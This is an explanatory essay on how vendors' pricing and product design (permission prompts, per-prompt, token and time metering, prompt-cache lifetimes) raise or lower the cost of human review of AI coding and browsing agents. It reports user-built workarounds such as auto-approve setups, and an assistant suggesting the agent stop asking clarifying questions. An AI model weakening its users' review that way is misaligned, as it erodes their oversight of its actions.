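# How pricing and product design make human review of AI agents cheap or costly

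## What human review consists of and when it is worth its cost

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as those for running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages. It changes things as it works, unlike a chatbot, whose answers have no effect until someone acts on them. In human review, a person checks the agent's plan, one of its actions or its finished work, and has the power to stop or change it. Every check takes time or money, and much of that depends on how companies design and price the agents they sell. The amount of review therefore depends on those choices as well as on how careful people are.

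Two tasks will serve as examples. A developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in an online shop's payment page. The agent reads the code, edits several files and runs some tests. Someone else asks ChatGPT to book a restaurant table for Friday, and an agent opens a web browser, compares a few places and fills in the booking form. Some mistakes in these tasks, such as clumsy code or a poor shortlist, are easy to fix, but others, such as a deleted customer database or a deposit that the restaurant keeps, are hard or impossible to undo.

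### Four forms of review

In plan approval, the user reviews the agent's plan before the work begins. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and in most setups it cannot edit the source until the user accepts it.

A permission prompt comes in the middle of the work and concerns a single action. Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) or reach the network. For the restaurant task, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* has the user approve access to a website and then answer requests for confirmation along the way. The default setting asks at every new site, according to Notebookcheck, and bookings and payments need their own confirmation even on an approved site. Other systems require approval for similar actions. Mistral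 AI's *Safety and approvals* says that the company's agent will stop before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The research system in *Magentic-UI* (2025) requires approval for purchases, emails and submitted forms, but not for ordinary search queries.

Live monitoring means watching the agent work and interrupting when it goes wrong. Review of finished work comes last, when the developer reads the diff (a list of every changed line) and the diner checks the date and the number of seats.

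These forms of review catch different problems. A plan shows the overall approach, but the agent may depart from it. A prompt lets the reviewer stop an irreversible step but shows little of its context. A diff shows all the code that changed, but not a command that copied a password file without changing the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review code carefully are not reliably more careful when approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

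It is less certain how much of each form of review happens in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers talked mostly about reviewing finished work, and live monitoring was rare. But a year later, 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 40.2% of survey respondents let the agent run with little active monitoring. These results probably conflict less than they seem to, because "watching" can mean an occasional glance, and the few interviewees who looked at the agent's logs mostly skimmed them.

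Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe work done before any particular task, such as keeping a list of things the agent may never delete. Such a list is a standing rule, meaning a decision made in advance to allow, forbid or ask about a whole kind of action. Setting the rule takes effort once, and the rule then applies to every later action of that kind.

### What a check costs

The largest part of review cost is usually the time a person spends reading and judging. This is harder with agents because the reader did not do the work. One developer in the interviews compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how the agent's code worked just to change a font size. After each correction, a careful reader starts again, because the agent may have changed other places too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% rated understanding and reviewing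 code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agent's output. But 83% of the same people also said that agents had reduced their workload, so checking can be hard work and still leave the user better off than doing the job alone.

Review also takes time because the user has to switch between tasks. A prompt that takes five seconds to answer may arrive while the user is writing an email, and the agent product doesn't record how long the user then needs to resume writing. The whole task can finish later too, because the agent may stand idle until the person answers. Finally, review can raise the bill, since an agent that explains its plan or redoes a rejected step uses more tokens, the units of text in which vendors usually measure and price model use. Only 9% of the surveyed developers said that costs and usage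 limits had no effect on how they used agents.

The vendor controls much of how human review works. It decides which actions trigger a prompt, what the prompt shows, whether the agent can do other work while it waits, what the bill counts and which setting is the default. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how far an agent acts without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. Anthropic's browser agent handles the same sort of task differently in different panels. In one side panel, the user approves a plan, and the agent then works alone within it, asking again only before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. In another panel, there is no plan and the agent asks before each action. Users can often change modes, but only to those the vendor offers. The browser agent's modes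 range from approving each action by hand to skipping all approvals, with nothing checking the actions automatically.

Vendors also change these terms after people have started using a product. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on several plans would start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and that customers on those plans would no longer pay for that model's tokens.

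Vendors have little or no control over other parts of the cost of review, such as what an hour of the user's time is worth, how well the user knows the code, and what else is going on that day. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* described almost abandoning review under delivery pressure, and redesigning a prompt would not have changed the deadline.

### The break-even condition

A check is worth making when the loss it can expect to prevent exceeds what it costs:

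p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the check catches the harm if it is there, L the size of the loss and c the review cost.

If a permission prompt takes 30 seconds of a person's time, at $90 an hour, each check costs $0.75. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the check catches half of those, it is worth its cost only if a harmful action would cause a loss of more than $0.75 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5), or $1,500. If the check takes five seconds instead, its cost falls to $0.125 and the threshold to $250.

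A restaurant deposit of $60 is below both figures, so at that error rate no prompt about it is worth reading. A command that touches the shop's customer database may put far more than either figure at risk. The result depends as much on p as on c. If the booking agent gets one booking in a hundred wrong, the five-second check is worth its cost for any loss above $25, including the deposit.

The formula omits the work wasted when a reviewer blocks a harmless action. It also omits the other uses of a reviewer's attention. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical treatment, notes that a reviewer who rechecks a reliable piece of software has less capacity left for a fragile one, so c should include the value of the best check that the person skipped. Finally, the formula uses an average, which is a poor guide to disasters. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for choosing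 between acting, asking and staying silent, weighs the harm from interruptions and errors much as the break-even condition does, but adds two limits that hold however large the expected benefit. The agent may not act in the outside world when its authorization is unknown, and the probability of a loss beyond a set severity must stay under a ceiling. The ceiling seems right for the customer database, because a firm that the loss would bankrupt cannot average it over the days when nothing goes wrong.

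Of the four quantities, p is perhaps the easiest to get wrong, because successful review hides it. In Azevedo's worked example, an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right about 90% of the time. Anyone who judges the agent by the finished work will estimate its error rate at 10% instead of 33%, and may then cut the review that caught most of the errors.

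Some people behave roughly as the condition recommends. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people handle false output from language models, a quarter of the participants decided whether to check based on the expected consequences of an error, while 11% did not check at all. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were least likely to approve requests without careful review when the requests were to read secrets or other sensitive files (21% often did so), and most likely when they were for access to the internet and connected tools (36%). This difference is in the direction the condition recommends, but it is modest.

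Other results in the same survey point the opposite way. For six of seven action types, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where L is high, approved actions without close review *more* often than other developers did. Of the people who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after an adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. The data are self-reports from a sample that the researchers did not design to be representative, and they cannot show why this happens. But they make it hard to believe that people decide when to review by working out the inequality.

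An AI agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a person for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either keep searching for an answer or ask a person for a fee. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask, and that number rises with the fee. In the paper's example, the agent should ask at once when the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failure when it is 3, after three failures when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

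### When the person checking also chooses the effort

The arithmetic above cut the check from 30 seconds to five and left d at one half. That was generous. Someone who reads a command for five seconds will miss things that half a minute would have revealed. If the catch rate falls in proportion to the time, from 50% to about 8%, the threshold goes straight back to $1,500 and the faster check has gained nothing. A quicker prompt helps only if the reviewer keeps more than a sixth of the original catch rate, which a clearer display might achieve and mere haste might not. So d depends on effort, and effort depends on what it costs the person who makes it. (It also falls as similar requests repeat.)

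Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a model around this choice. A worker picks two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability D of handing the task to the AI (the paper writes a small d). The other is s, the effort put into checking the result. More effort raises φ(s), the chance of detecting an error, but each further bit of effort adds less. If the worker finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The expected cost to the worker is

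cost(D, s) = D × K(s) + (1 − D) × C_w

where K(s) is the cost of a task that the worker hands over:

K(s) = C_v(s) + C_a + C_w × φ(s) × (1 − p_a)

With probability 1 − D, the worker does the job at its full cost, C_w. Otherwise, the worker bears the cost of running the AI (C_a) and checking its output (C_v). If the AI is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p_a, and the check catches the error, the worker also bears the cost of redoing the job.

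The worker gains from a success, loses from a failure, and chooses D and s to come out as well as possible after costs. The employer has a similar balance with different weights: more at stake in the outcome, and only a fraction of the worker's effort to pay for. Checking then pays, for the worker, when

(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] > C_v(s)

where b is the worker's benefit from success, ℓ the loss from failure and p_w the chance that the worker succeeds by hand. This is the break-even condition again. The chance of an AI error stands in for p and the detection rate for d, and the square bracket is what a caught error is worth. The employer's version has the same form with a larger bracket and a smaller cost.

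In the paper's example, a worker can gain by handing a job to the AI unchecked while the employer loses. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of the effort. For a worker of medium efficiency, doing the job by hand takes effort valued at 2.5. Handing it over unchecked saves that 2.5 but loses the worker 1.4 in expected success, a net gain of 1.1. The employer saves 0.75 and loses 2.6, ending up 1.85 worse off than if the worker had done the job.

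Whether this worker checks at all depends on their skill at finding errors, measured here from 0 to 1. Below about 0.18, even the first moment of checking takes more effort than it is worth to the worker, who rationally skips it. At 0.3, the worker checks at about half of full effort and catches 23% of the AI's errors, which still leaves the employer 0.5 worse off than with manual work. Full effort would put the employer 0.3 ahead, but the worker has no reason to make it because it would lower their own net benefit, if only by about 0.1.

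No one in this story is lazy or deceived. The gap comes entirely from the different weights, and it closes if worker and employer share the same gains, losses and costs, as they do when a self-employed developer checks an agent's work on a private project. (The vendor's interests are a further matter.)

The model is weak evidence about real workplaces. Huang and colleagues chose the example values to make the effects visible, and their only real data come from a single clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The 9% catch rate they infer rests on a difference of one case, since the AI alone got 14 right and the clinician with the AI got 15. The model does establish that unchecked delegation needs no psychological explanation and can set in suddenly. The worker's net benefit is linear in D, so the best choice is to hand over everything or nothing, and a small change in skill or cost can switch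 it from one to the other.

Better AI can cause such a flip. If the AI's success rate in the example rises from 65% to 70%, still below the worker's 75%, some fast workers who are poor at spotting errors stop doing the job by hand and start delegating it unchecked, which leaves the employer worse off. In this model, the effect disappears once the AI is at least as reliable as the worker. The reason to check is then to catch any rare, costly errors that remain.

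Lowering the cost of checking works more dependably on a worker of middling skill. For a worker with a skill of 0.3, cutting that cost by a fifth raises the best level of effort from about 0.5 to 0.75 and the share of errors caught from 23% to 31%, which is just enough for the employer to do as well as with manual work.

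## What the bill counts: prompts, tokens, running time and seats

A developer can spend an hour reviewing a diff without adding to the vendor's bill. If the developer finds a fault and tells the agent to fix it, the charge for the fix depends on metering, which is the vendor's choice of what the bill counts.

Write m for the charge. It reduces what a caught error is worth, so a check now pays when

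p × d × (L − m) > c

where c covers only the person's time and the delay. For a command that could delete the shop's customer database, m makes no difference. For a clumsy function that would waste a dollar of somebody's time next month, a charge of a dollar is reason enough to leave it alone, or to fix it by hand. Metering therefore matters mostly for small faults, which are probably most of what a reviewer finds.

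The common meters price a correction quite differently:

| What the bill counts | One more correction adds | A two-hour wait for the user adds | Stopping a bad run early saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | As much as the original task | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tokens | The cost of the text processed, which is higher in a long conversation | Nothing directly | The tokens the agent would still have used |
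| Running time | The extra minutes of work | Nothing or two hours' charge, depending on the vendor | The minutes the agent would still have run |
| Seats | Nothing, until the user reaches a limit | Nothing | Nothing, until the user reaches a limit |

Many products combine two or more of these.

### Counting prompts

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, billed for its coding assistant Copilot by the prompt from June 2025 to June 2026. (A prompt here is a message from the user to the agent, not an agent's request for permission.) Each prompt counted as one "premium request", and whatever the agent then did by itself, such as searching files or running tests, used no additional requests. In the command-line version, asking for a plan used one request, and asking for changes to it in a follow-up message used another.

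The $10-a-month Pro plan included 300 requests, and the $39 Pro+ plan included 1,500. Further requests cost $0.04 each. Stronger models used up more requests per prompt. Around the end of 2025, GitHub counted a prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one request, to Claude Opus 4.5 as three and to Claude Opus 4.1 as ten.

From July 10, 2025, GitHub charged one request for a whole session of its coding agent, which works in the background on GitHub's servers, however many files the agent changed. The company advertised that the same allowance would cover up to 20 times more tasks. That October, it added "real-time steering", which GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) presented as a way to guide the agent while it works. Steering made live monitoring useful, but the documentation at the time listed a charge of one request, times the model's multiplier,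 for each steering comment.

Suppose the developer with the faulty payment page writes one long instruction and leaves the agent to it. That is one request. If the same task takes six corrections, it is seven. At the price of extra requests, the two ways of working cost:

| Model | Multiplier | One instruction | One instruction and six corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | $0.04 | $0.28 |
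| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | $0.12 | $0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | $0.40 | $2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, annual plans after June 2026 | 27 | $1.08 | $7.56 |

The last row exists because GitHub left existing annual subscribers on the old system, with higher multipliers, when it moved everyone else to a new one.

Despite the seven-to-one ratio, the sums are small next to the value of a professional's time. At the $90 an hour used earlier, $0.04 pays for 1.6 seconds of work and $1.08 pays for 43 seconds, so saving four cents was not a good reason for anyone on that wage to skip a useful correction.

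The monthly allowance probably mattered more than the price of an extra request. Unused requests did not carry over, so a user with plenty left at the end of the month could correct the agent at no extra charge. A user who had run out, and had not set a budget for more, had to switch to one of the models included in the plan, which were mostly weaker. For anyone who expected to run out, each correction used a request they would need for another task later in the month. On Opus 4.1, the Pro allowance covered 30 unattended tasks, or four with six corrections each.

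Agreeing with the agent was free, though. According to the blog post *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*, clicking "Continue" when the code editor VS Code asked whether the agent should keep working did not count as a request, but typing an objection did. The post therefore recommended refining the wording of a prompt with a cheaper model, then using that one prompt to ask Opus 4.5 to analyze 30 documents. The stated aim was to stay in control without having to "burn premium requests" by stopping the expensive model when it strayed. This is one person's account, but it shows someone planning around the price of an interruption. The blogger still had to work on the instruction before the run began.

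A user could save in the same way by holding the six corrections and sending them in one message at the end, which would use two requests instead of seven. But by then the agent would have built later work on the early mistakes.

### Talking to the agent without sending a prompt

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar system until June 2025. Its paid plan allowed 500 requests a month, and each use of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, according to a company statement quoted in programmer Simon Willison's *Cursor* (2025). Extra requests cost a fixed $0.04 each, according to Cursor's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*. Some users found a way to keep correcting the agent without paying for another request.

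The trick relied on tool calls being free. The user installs a small program that the agent can call as a tool, and adds a standing instruction to call it whenever the task is unclear and again before finishing. Each call opens a window where the user types a comment. The comment goes back to the agent as the tool's result, so the agent carries on inside the request that the user has already paid for. An empty reply ends the task. ISimon3's *Interactive Feedback MCP*, one version of the program, called this a "workaround" for the monthly limit.

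Several people seem to have had the idea separately. In the Cursor forum thread *MCP Interactive Service*, other users posted links to similar tools, and one said they would not have written their own if they had found someone else's earlier. Cursor allowed 25 tool calls per request, and one participant reported that they could usually use only three to five before but could now use all 25.

Copilot users built the same thing. MCP Market's *Copilot Leecher* describes a "request_review" tool that keeps the agent waiting at the end of a task until the user comments. The stated reason is that charging by request made follow-up questions expensive.

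These tools are good evidence that some users noticed the charge and wanted more exchanges with the agent than they were willing to pay for. Once comments were free, these users had the agent ask for one before finishing every task. The tools are weak evidence of how much review the charge had prevented across all users, because people who write software to avoid a four-cent fee are unusual, and none of the projects published counts of corrections from before and after users adopted the tools. Some of the 25 tool calls the forum user boasted about may also have been new tasks added to an old request, which saves money without adding any review.

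Free comments did not always mean closer supervision, either. 4regab promised that *TaskSync*, another tool for Copilot, would lower costs through "human-in-the-loop workflows", but advised users to turn on auto-approve during setup, which lets the agent act without asking them. The tool also offered an autopilot that sent the agent prepared replies. Users who followed the setup advice had more say over the finished work but less over each action the agent took to produce it.

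### Counting tokens

Charging by the prompt became expensive for vendors as agents began to work for longer. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would stop charging by the prompt on June 1, because a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. GitHub had been paying much of the difference. Willison (2026), in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, noted that long runs reduced the company's margins, and that Windsurf, a competitor, had dropped a similar system a month earlier. Cursor had already switched in June 2025 to a plan that, according to Cursor (2025), included $20 of use of the leading models at the prices their makers charge developers.

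Since June 2026, Copilot's monthly plans have used credits worth one cent each. GitHub charges for input and output tokens at rates that vary by model.

To see what this does to a correction, it helps to know what an agent sends to the model. At each step, the product sends the whole conversation so far, including the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. The provider keeps a prompt cache, a stored copy of its processing of the earlier text, and charges less for reusing it. A correction that sets off k further steps in a conversation of N tokens therefore costs about

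k × N × (cached rate) + new text × (storage rate) + output × (output rate)

The first term grows with the length of the conversation, even if the correction is only "use the other date format".

Because annual subscribers stayed on the old system, one model can have two prices at the same time. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $0.50 per million tokens read from the cache, $6.25 per million tokens stored there and $25 per million tokens of output. If a conversation grew steadily to 200,000 tokens over 100 steps, with half of them written by the model, the agent would reread about 10 million tokens, at a cost of $5.00. Storing the text would add $1.25 and writing the output $2.50, for a total of $8.75.

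A correction might trigger five more steps and 10,000 tokens of new text, half of it output. It costs about $0.24 early in the run, when the conversation is 20,000 tokens long, and $0.69 at the end. Six such corrections spread evenly over the run add about $4.50, including the cost of rereading their text in all the later steps.

| Claude Opus 4.8, illustrative run | Counting prompts | Counting tokens |
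|---|---|---|
| Unattended run | $1.08 | $8.75 |
| Six corrections add | $6.48 | $4.50 |
| Increase in the bill | 600% | 51% |
| Unattended runs in a month's Pro+ allowance | 55 | 8 |
| Runs with six corrections in the same allowance | 7 | 5 |
| Saving from stopping halfway | Nothing | $5.63 |

(The token column uses the 7,000 monthly credits that GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* gives for Pro+.)

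Other runs would give different figures, but a correction stays cheap relative to the run as long as it triggers far fewer steps. A Pro+ subscriber who wanted to correct every run gave up 48 of 55 possible runs under the old system and gives up 3 of 8 under the new one. Most of this change comes from the fact that runs without corrections now cost more. A correction can even cost more in dollars than it did before. For Claude Sonnet 4, which once used a single request per prompt, the late correction in this example has gone from $0.04 to about $0.41.

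Stopping an agent early now also saves money, because users pay for the tokens it uses rather than a fixed price per request. If one run in ten has gone irrecoverably wrong by the halfway point, and a glance is enough to notice, the glance saves an average of $0.56 in tokens. That pays for 22 seconds of a $90-an-hour developer's attention, before counting any harm the agent might have done.

David Ramel, a journalist who uses Copilot to format articles, described June 1, the first day of usage-based billing, in Visual Studio Magazine's *Slammed by Copilot Usage-Based Billing on Day 1*. The agent normally flagged possible errors, proposed fixes and showed him each change to accept or reject. That day the feature broke, and Ramel spent hours trying to get Copilot to repair it. One session ran to 32 turns and touched 31 files, and his projected bill for the month was $180.

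Ramel asked Copilot how to spend less. Its suggestions included taking fewer back-and-forth turns, combining requests into one prompt, and accepting or skipping corrections in batches. It also drafted a reusable instruction for the agent not to ask exploratory questions unless it was blocked.

Some of the suggestions are harmless. Starting a fresh chat for each article, for example, makes every later correction cheaper because the agent has less old text to reread. But an agent that doesn't ask questions will act on its misunderstandings, and the person then has to find them in the finished article. The advice came from a model answering one customer and was not GitHub's policy, though anyone worried about a token bill might think of the same ways to save.

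Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reported that some users had exhausted a month's credits in less than a day. According to TechSpot, many users were reconsidering how, and how often, they used AI. They may have reviewed a larger share of the agent's work if they responded by giving it shorter tasks, or a smaller share if they sent fewer corrections. Neither report distinguishes between these two responses.

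### Counting running time

A vendor that runs the agent on its own computers can also charge for running time. This could make review expensive in a way that the other meters do not, because an agent that stops to ask a question may wait hours for an answer.

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for companies that want to run agents on its infrastructure, doesn't charge for the time an agent spends waiting for the user's next message or for permission to use a tool. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of $0.08 per hour on top of tokens, measured to the millisecond and only while the session is running. A developer who leaves a permission prompt unanswered during a two-hour meeting pays nothing for the wait.

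Without the exemption, the meeting would have cost $0.16, the price of about six seconds of the developer's time. Running time is a minor part of the bill even when the agent is busy. In Anthropic's example, an hour's work by Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, of which $0.50 is for tokens and $0.08 is for running time. If a correction keeps the agent busy for ten more minutes, the extra running time costs a little over a cent.

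So the exemption is sensible, but it can hardly change anyone's behavior at this price. It would be worth something to a company with a thousand sessions waiting overnight for approval, since 14 hours at the full rate would come to $1,120. (A company with a thousand unanswered requests every morning has a more serious problem than the bill.)

Copilot's coding agent runs on GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs that GitHub meters by the minute. In 2025 GitHub fixed the price of a session at one request, but the minutes still varied with how long the agent took, and the announcement made no exception for time spent waiting. According to GitHub's *Overview of request-based billing (legacy)*, the minutes come out of a monthly allowance shared with the account's other automated jobs. A round of corrections could therefore leave a team with fewer free minutes for its own tests.

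Time-based billing can also make short interventions relatively expensive by setting a minimum charge. When a developer uses Anthropic's code execution tool without web search or web fetch, Anthropic bills each use for at least five minutes. Each organization gets 1,550 free hours a month and then pays $0.05 an hour, so a ten-second test to check a correction costs as much as a five-minute one, which is less than half a cent. On a machine that cost several dollars an hour, the same rule would give people a reason to save up their corrections.

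### Seats and usage limits

With a pure seat price, the customer pays a fixed amount per user, however much anyone corrects the agent. Few AI companies now sell unlimited use this way. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public pricing of the 50 companies on Forbes magazine's 2026 list of leading AI firms. Of the 29 products with visible pricing, 16 were flat subscriptions with a usage quota. Another 23 products had no public pricing, so the share across all products is unknown. Older software companies that charge by the seat have tended to add usage charges on top.

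Under a quota, corrections are free for most of the month, until the quota runs out. Individual Copilot subscribers can then upgrade, pay for more credits or wait for the next month. Business customers share a pool of credits, and when it is empty, the company decides whether to pay for more or stop.

Northwestern University gives each of its Copilot users a monthly cap so that a few heavy users cannot use up the shared pool. It expects the cap to affect fewer than 10% of them. For the rest, one more correction costs nothing. Those who reach the cap lose access to Copilot until the next month, possibly in the middle of a task. They can still read the agent's half-finished code and repair it by hand, but they can't ask the agent what it was trying to do. Before June 2026, Copilot users who had run out of requests could continue with a cheaper model, but GitHub removed that option when it started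 counting tokens instead of requests.

A limit can affect people before they reach it, but only if they know how much they have used. Until July 2026, Copilot's usage page showed many business users a percentage of an individual budget they did not have. GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026) acknowledged this problem and announced that the page would also show the number of credits used. A developer who cannot see their usage, and whose employer pays the bill, has no financial reason to hold back a correction.

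This arrangement is rather favorable to review. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the employer wants more checking than the worker will choose to do. If the employer also pays for the corrections, the worker spends only time and effort, while a freelancer with a personal subscription also pays the charge. A tight budget may remove this advantage, because a manager who looks at a usage report sees what the corrections cost but has no comparable figure for the losses they prevented.

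### Does metering change how much people review?

No study appears to have isolated the effect of metering on review. Gupta's survey covers prices, not what customers do. Few of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said costs had no effect on how they used agents, but a developer might respond to costs by choosing a cheaper model and still check the agent's work just as carefully.

When Copilot changed its billing in June 2026, monthly subscribers began paying by the token while annual subscribers kept paying by the prompt. GitHub presumably has the records to compare the two groups, but the results would be hard to interpret as a natural experiment. Annual subscribers could choose to leave the old system, so those who stayed may have been people who rarely corrected the agent anyway. Their prices also changed on the same day, when GitHub raised the multiplier for Claude Opus 4.6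 from 3 to 27 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 to 6. If they then sent fewer corrections, the cause could have been the higher price as easily as the unit of payment.

A better study would randomly assign developers to pay by the prompt, by the token or by a flat fee, with the same agent, model and tasks. The researchers would set the rates so that a typical session cost about the same in each group, and have participants pay from money they could otherwise keep. They would also plant faults in the agent's work and measure how many remained at the end, how early participants caught the others, and how long they spent reading. Counting messages alone would be misleading, because two careful messages can correct as much as seven hasty ones. Reading time matters because people may read less if they expect to leave small faults alone, even though reading is free under all three schemes.

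Showing the running total to only half of each group would separate the effect of the price from the effect of seeing it. If the arithmetic in this section is roughly right, the price itself should matter most to people who pay their own bills, use the most expensive models or are close to a limit, and very little to salaried developers drawing on a shared pool. A large effect among these developers would suggest that they were reacting to seeing the total rise.

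## What waiting for a person costs

The agent has been working on the payment page for half an hour when it asks to run a command that changes the shop's database. The developer, who is writing an email in another window, notices the permission prompt seven minutes later, reads the command for 30 seconds and allows it. The agent runs the command, sends the result to the model and carries on.

At $90 an hour, the developer's reading time cost $0.75. The delay also left the agent idle for seven and a half minutes, and the developer had to leave the email and then recover their train of thought. The provider may have discarded its stored copy of the conversation during the wait. If so, it has to process half an hour's work again before the agent can take another step. That reprocessing can cost more than the reading did, and it costs the same whether the answer is yes or no.

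### The agent's idle time

An agent earns no wages while it waits for a person, and Anthropic's managed service doesn't charge for running time during the wait. But the user gets the result later, which matters a lot if a shop can't take payments until the agent's fix is approved, and hardly at all if nobody was going to look at the fix until the next day.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily work. The median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. Waiting for people made up 92% of the time sessions were open. Sessions left open for days account for much of this, and the share falls to 64% if each wait is capped at an hour.

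Little of the waiting seems to have happened at permission prompts. For most Codex tool calls, the logs show how much time passed in addition to the tool's own running time. This extra time, which would include any wait for approval, had a median of 0.13 seconds and exceeded 10 seconds in only one call in a hundred. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain some of the longest delays. These developers mostly kept the agent waiting after it had finished a request, while they read its work or wrote a new instruction, or after they had gone home.

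### Restarting a long conversation

Claude Code resends the whole conversation at every step because, as Anthropic explains, the model retains nothing between requests. Before the model produces any output, it converts all of this text into an internal working state, which takes a lot of computation.

A prompt cache saves that state. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads the saved state and processes only what is new. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes an agent that fixes a failing test in five requests: the original instruction, then one request each after reading the test, reading the file under test, editing that file and running the test again. Each request repeats everything before it, but the model processes each piece of text in full only once. If text near the beginning of the conversation changed, the model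 would have to process everything after it again.

Storing the state takes up space, so the provider deletes it after a period without use. Anthropic offers lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, and each use resets the lifetime. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the lifetime is counted from the start of a request, not from the end of the model's response. If the response takes four minutes to write, a person with a five-minute cache has about one minute to answer before the cache expires.

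Suppose the conversation has reached 200,000 tokens and the model's base price is $5 per million input tokens. Reading this history from the cache costs a tenth of the base price, so it adds $0.10 to the next step. If a five-minute cache has expired, the provider processes and stores the history again at 1.25 times the base price, or $1.25, which is 12.5 times the cost of the cached read. Storing it for an hour costs twice the base price, or $2.00.

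Using the current price list from Anthropic, the same history costs:

| Model | Base price per million tokens | Next step, cache alive | Next step, five-minute cache expired | Next step, one-hour cache expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $0.10 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.04 | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.04 | $2.00 | $3.20 |

Restarting a conversation with Opus has become cheaper, but the price of continuing without a break has fallen faster. Rewriting the five-minute cache now costs 25 times as much as a cached step on Opus 5.5, and 50 times as much on Fable 5.2.

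For a developer using Opus 5.5 with a five-minute cache, the late approval therefore added $0.96 to the bill, more than the $0.75 spent on reading the command. The developer pays for a correction only when the reviewer finds a fault, but pays the restart charge whenever the answer is late, so that charge belongs in the cost of the check itself. With the error and catch rates assumed earlier, an expired cache raises the loss above which a 30-second check is worth making from $1,500 to $3,420.

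Other vendors keep the cache for different lengths of time. In the forum thread *How long does Cursor's prompt cache persist before expiring?*, a reply from Cursor said the cache lasts 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT 5.6, and that Cursor could not offer longer than the model's provider allowed. A customer in the same thread returned to a conversation after a five-day holiday and found no charge for rebuilding the cache. Cursor does not charge for cache writes on its own models, so a late answer on those models adds nothing to the user's token bill.

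### How often people come back too late

*TokTier* (2026) used the *TraceLab* logs to calculate what share of a step's input came from the cache after gaps of different lengths. The average was 96% after less than a minute, 93% after one to five minutes, 70% after five to fifteen, 58% after fifteen to sixty, and 17% after more than an hour.

To estimate this cost, Zhu and colleagues recalculated the bill as if no cache had ever expired while a user was away. At list prices, the total fell from $40,431 to $35,242, a saving of 12.8%. *TraceLab*, the website of the research group SyFI, reports a saving of 15.8% in a larger version of the data, with 20.3% for Claude and 6.4% for Codex. These figures are upper bounds, because no provider keeps every cache forever. They also come from researchers' own use of the agents. The average saving per affected step was about $0.30, or 12 seconds of a developer's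 time at $90 an hour.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, based on a day's records from a coding agent in commercial use. The data cover 35,037 sessions on a system with a five-minute cache. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, a range that spans the cache limit. The cache expired at least once in 59.4% of sessions, and rebuilding expired caches accounted for 31.5% of the estimated cost. This includes pauses in which the agent was waiting for another agent rather than a person. Neither study separates the time people spent reviewing from the time they spent on other things.

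Longer cache lifetimes would avoid most of these charges, but the provider would have to store more. Zhu and colleagues estimate that extending the lifetime from five minutes to an hour would raise the share of input served from the cache from about 94% to 98.6% and require about 2.7 times as much storage for paused conversations. It is therefore reasonable for the provider to charge something for a late answer, but the provider still decides whether to bill it separately, raise the price of every write, or leave it off the bill.

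### The dispute over Claude Code's cache

In spring 2026, Claude Code users discovered that the lifetime had changed. Anthropic had announced on February 1 that it was raising the lifetime from five minutes to an hour. A user called cnighswonger later analyzed 119,866 calls to the model and reported that some had gone back to five minutes on March 6.

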